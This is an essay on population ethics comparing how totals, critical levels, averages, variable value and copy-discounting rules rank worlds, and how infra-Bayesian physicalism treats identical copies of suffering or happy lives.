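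Each row below starts with a single life worth 10. The next column adds a life worth −6, and the one after that adds a second life identical to the −6 life in every detail. The last column contains only the original life and a life worth 1.

| Rule | Life worth 10 | Add a life worth −6 | Add an identical second one | Add only a life worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 4 | −2 | 11 |
| Critical level of 2 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 7 |
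| Average | 10 | 2 | −0.67 | 5.5 |
| Ng's variable value, k = 0.9 | 10 | 3.8 | −1.8 | 10.45 |
| Each distinct life once | 10 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Repeats weighted by square root | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Best-off life only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the best-off rule satisfies monotonicity. The others all count the first wretched life as harmful, but they give different results for its duplicate. Some also count too many lives as harmful. With averages, or with a critical level of 2, adding a person whose life is worth 1 makes the world worse, although that person is glad to be alive and nobody else loses anything.

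### Totals and critical levels

If a world's value is the sum of the values of its lives, an added life is harmful if it is worth less than 0, no matter who else exists. The usual objection to using a sum is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. A thousand excellent lives worth 10 each add up to 10,000, but 100,001 lives barely worth living, at 0.1 each, add up to 10,000.1, so the second world ranks higher.

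Defenders of totals can reply that, according to Blackorby and colleagues, any rule leads to the repugnant conclusion if it meets some basic conditions, doesn't favour inequality and never counts a good life as harmful. A rule that meets the basic conditions and doesn't favour inequality can therefore avoid the repugnant conclusion only by counting some good lives as harmful, as averages and critical levels do.

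A total also lets small benefits outweigh great suffering, since seven lives worth 1 more than make up for one worth −6. Someone who dislikes this can give bad lives extra weight before adding. If bad lives count three times, about the ratio that participants wanted in one of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, the first wretched life in the table lowers the value from 10 to −8.

In 1984, Blackorby and Donaldson proposed that adding a life improves the world only if that life is worth more than a critical level c, not just more than 0. With c = 2, the thousand excellent lives have a total value of 8,000 and the 100,001 poor ones about −190,000, so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows.

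The result instead is what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. Adding one person whose life is worth −1 lowers the value by 3, while adding four people whose lives are worth 1 lowers it by 4, so adding the miserable person is better. The same arithmetic ranks a world containing only the miserable person above a world containing only the other four. It also changes which worlds are net negative. If the empty world has a value of 0, a world containing only one person, whose life is worth 1, has a value of −1 and ranks below nothing.

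Blackorby and colleagues accept the sadistic conclusion and give two reasons not to worry about it. First, for any fixed number of people, lives worth 1 are still better than lives worth −1. The order reverses only when there are more of the mildly good lives than of the bad ones, and each extra mildly good life already counts as a loss under the rule. Second, if any available world has an average above the critical level, the best available world does too, so nobody would then have to settle for a miserable or mediocre world.

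The second reason doesn't help with additions. In the example that starts from a life worth 10, adding the miserable person gives an average of 4.5 and adding the four others gives 2.8. Both are above the critical level, and the rule still ranks adding the miserable person higher. Choosing a different c doesn't solve the problem either. Greaves describes the choice as a dilemma because, if c is low, an enormous population with lives just above c can still rank above a much happier one, and if c is high, the rule counts adding quite good lives as bad.

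One could replace the critical level with a range. On the critical-range views that the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines, adding a life within the range makes the world neither better, worse, nor equally good. Thornley objects that lives with nothing good or bad in them can then cancel out the value of other lives. With a range from 0 to 4, for example, adding a life worth 10 is an improvement, but adding it together with two blank lives isn't. A single loss function can't represent this kind of incomparability. It also can't represent the neutrality about happy lives in the procreation asymmetry, since adding a life worth 5 and adding a life worth 10 would then have to be equally good.

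### Averages and diminishing value

If a value function averages the worth of all lives, an added life is harmful when it is worth less than the current average. This represents an objection to suffering poorly because, as with averages over copies, adding a wretched life can count as an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of two people with lives worth 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding someone with a life worth −2 raises the average to about −3.3. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. Averaging implies that people there ought to have children, because doing so would raise the average.

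A simple fix is to use the average when it is positive and the total when it isn't. Every added life worth less than 0 then counts as harmful, even when the average is already negative. But adding a good life that is below the average still counts as harmful, and a world with one person can still rank above a world with any number of people who are all very slightly less happy.

The repair also leaves the ranking dependent on people the choice doesn't affect. Blackorby and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a parent with a disabled child. The parent can spend some money on the child, whose life will then be worth 5 instead of 0, or on having a second child with a life worth 6. The parent's life is worth 6 either way. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

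| Value of Euclid's life | Average if the parent helps the child | Average if the parent has a second child |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| −10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The parent should help the child if Euclid was happy but have another child if he was miserable. Euclid's happiness seems irrelevant to this choice. Total and critical-level value functions avoid this problem because his life adds the same amount to the value of both options.

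Variable value behaves like a total in small populations and like an average in large ones. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because f(n) has a ceiling, which is 10 when k is 0.9, so the combined value of any number of lives worth 0.1 each can't exceed 1. But it shares the faults of averages in a milder form. Adding a life worth 0.5 to a single life worth 10 lowers the value to 9.975. Adding a life worth −0.5 to a single life worth −10 raises the value to −9.975, so a bad life counts as an improvement.

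Ng accepts that some good lives will count as harmful, but replies that with k close to 1 this happens only when the new lives are much worse than the existing ones or the population is already very large. If k is 0.99, for example, a life added to one worth 10 counts as harmful only if it is worth less than about 0.05. Arrhenius answers that the problem remains for large populations, and that raising k brings back conclusions much like the repugnant conclusion.

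Theodore Sider found a formula, which he doesn't endorse, that never counts adding a good life as harmful or adding a bad one as beneficial. The best of the good lives counts in full, the next best is multiplied by k, the one after that by k², and so on. The bad lives are weighted the same way in a separate list, starting with the worst. The formula favours inequality. With k = 0.9, it ranks two people with welfare of 100 and 20 above two people with 62 each, even though the second pair has more welfare in total.

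It also implies that adding a barely good life can outweigh adding a terrible one. Suppose a hundred people have lives worth −100. Adding another such life lowers the world's value by less than 0.003, because the life's value is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰⁰. Adding a life worth 0.1 raises the world's value by the full 0.1, because it would be the only good life. The rule counts every terrible life as harmful, but it gives this one so little weight that adding both people is an improvement.

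### Whether an identical copy adds anything

Sider's formula gives a newcomer's agony less weight because other people are already in agony. This discount is hard to defend, though it seems more natural when the others are exact copies of the newcomer having exactly the same experiences.

A thought experiment by Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, supports such a discount. All of humanity lives in a simulation that runs in perfect step in 100 places. The operators are running out of money and can either keep one copy for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing everything. Both options have an expected one surviving copy, so someone who counts every copy in full should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would agree. The gamble is 1% as good as the safe option if identical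 copies count once in total, and 10% as good if value grows with the square root of the number of copies.

The preference could also come from ordinary caution or a horror of human extinction. A commenter suggested imagining that another 50 copies are safe elsewhere, and thought indifference then seemed more reasonable. But this doesn't show that every copy counts in full, because the other rules now also rate the options as equal or nearly equal. Counting copies only once makes them exactly equal, and using square roots gives 7.14 for the safe option and 7.12 for the gamble.

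A more fundamental argument is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, so it can't matter. Kosoy's example, in which two servers become one machine that double-checks its work or just has thicker wires, seemed to show this. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes Ignore-Copies, a moral view based on the same idea.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the opposite view, that two brains in the same state have two experiences, and explains how to count them. His example is a computer in which every wire is divided lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, because current could still cross the line if something blocked its path. Once insulation separates the halves, each half would go on computing by itself if the other received different inputs. There are then two computers and two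 experiences, and moving them apart makes no further difference.

On this account, thicker wires don't add an experience. Neither does checking every step twice, as long as the two results are combined before the next step, because each duplicated piece is too small to support an experience by itself. Cases where the insulation leaks at random fall in between. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences can then be a fraction, and that even a single computer made of unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of an experience that feels exactly like a whole one.

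Fractional experiences are strange, but they are a reasonable answer to the argument from thicker wires. A quantity can matter even if it has no sharp boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how long a slowly fading headache lasted, but it was still worse than a much shorter one.

Bostrom counts both experiences mainly for ethical reasons. If a copy added no experience, there would be nothing wrong with duplicating a brain in severe pain, and torture would be harmless whenever the victim's exact brain state already existed elsewhere. Whether pricking your finger causes any pain would also depend on events in distant galaxies.

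Someone could agree that there are two experiences and still deny that they matter twice as much as one. The best argument for this appeals to variety. McGinn, in *The Value of a Life*, claims that losing a species is less bad if another species is indistinguishable from it, and that the value of a human life similarly depends on which other lives exist. One of Dai's commenters imagines nine identical Bobs and one Alice, where eight of the ten have to die, and thinks it would be wrong to choose the eight at random when Alice is the only one of her kind. Lorenzo, in *Lorenzo's Shortform*, quotes a paper that uses the term "replication futility" for the intuition that once Alice's life is part of the universe, repeating it adds nothing.

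These examples all concern good things. Variety is a reason to prefer a new good life to a repeat, but it is no reason to mind repeated agony less. A second copy of a book adds little to a library, but a second victim suffers everything the first does. A value function could therefore count a repeated good life only once while counting every repeat of a bad life in full. The two wretched lives in the table would then lower the value from 10 to −2, and a duplicate of the life worth 10 would add nothing.

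Counting every repeat only once also makes trivial differences very important. If two people suffer the same agony in identical white rooms, the harm is 6, but a blue dot on one wall makes their experiences differ and raises the harm to 12. Discounting lives according to how similar they are could smooth out this jump. But millions of caged hens with nearly the same miserable life might then count for little more than one hen, much as in Sider's treatment of a crowded hell.

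### What infra-Bayesian physicalism can count

Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't count identical copies, because running P a second time leaves α unchanged. So every loss function, monotone or not, gives the same loss to a universe that runs P once and a universe that runs it a trillion times.

With the conservative bridge transform, an agent can use totals, critical levels or averages, but only over distinct lives. Adding the second wretched life in the table would then leave the value at 4, 0 or 2, depending on the rule. The agent can't use square-root weighting, because it requires a count of repeated lives.

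Assigning a higher loss to a larger program that simulates two identical victims in separate rooms does not restore the count. The larger program's output follows from the output of a program that simulates only one victim, and vice versa. Since the universe runs logically equivalent programs together or not at all, a universe with one victim also runs the larger program.

Even after the repair, the theory can't represent the view that two identical sufferers are twice as bad as one. This makes no practical difference for people alive today, because no two of them have exactly the same memories and surroundings, so even a million prisoners in one camp are a million distinct computations. It would matter a great deal if somebody ran one suffering program on a million computers, because the agent would see no benefit in switching off all but one of them.

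### Universes large enough to contain everything

Exact repeats could also be common even if nobody makes copies. Bostrom argued that the universe is quite likely infinite and that random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If repeats count for nothing, nobody can add a new experience to such a universe, so it makes no difference whether someone tortures a man or gives a child an ice cream. Bostrom considers this a strong reason to count repeats.

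He also argues that if identical experiences counted as one, we could not trust our measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly get a reading of 3.1, but we can trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common. If each possible experience counted only once, accurate readings would be no more common than mistaken ones.

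Weighting a group of identical lives by the square root of its size is little better than counting the group as one life. As in the argument about torture inside quarks, adding one more victim to a trillion identical ones barely worsens the total, and adding one to infinitely many doesn't worsen it.

Totals have a different problem, because infinitely many good and bad lives have no definite sum. But an agent that uses totals can ignore everyone its choice doesn't affect. Creating someone with a life worth −6 is then worse by 6, however many other people there are. Blackorby and colleagues describe space colonists who have lost all contact with Earth. If the colonists use totals or critical levels, they can make a decision without knowing whether anybody on Earth is still alive. An agent that counts identical lives only once can't ignore unaffected people this way, because how much a new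 victim matters depends on whether the same life exists somewhere out of reach.

Averages depend on distant people too. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when a finite universe contains enough people unaffected by a choice, averaging ranks the options as a critical-level rule would, with the critical level set at the unaffected people's average. If a million other people have lives worth 2 on average, adding a life worth 10 raises the overall average by about 0.000008, and adding a life worth 1 lowers it by about 0.000001. These changes are in the same proportion as the +8 and −1 that a critical level of 2 would give. The same result holds for variable value. If the unaffected people's average is −5, both rules count adding a life worth −3 as an improvement.

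An agent that counts repeats once can still make sensible choices if it isn't certain that the universe contains everything. If it is 99% sure, the expected harm of creating P is again only 0.004, but the expected value of a 0.01 benefit also shrinks, to 0.0001, so the agent still refuses to create P to get that benefit. If everything already exists, all the options are equally good, so the agent can choose as if it were sure that the universe is small.

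This works only if the good and bad experiences are equally likely to exist already, and simple experiences are probably easier to find in a large universe than complicated ones. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that an exact copy of a hen's brief agony already exists elsewhere, but only a 10% chance that one exists of a person's enjoyment of a meal, which is shaped by a lifetime of memories. If new, the agony would add 0.4 to the loss and the meal would subtract 0.05. The agent therefore expects the agony to add 0.04 and the meal to subtract 0.045, so it accepts a trade it would have refused in a small universe. In a universe that is large but doesn't contain everything, counting repeats once gives the least weight to the suffering of the simplest minds.
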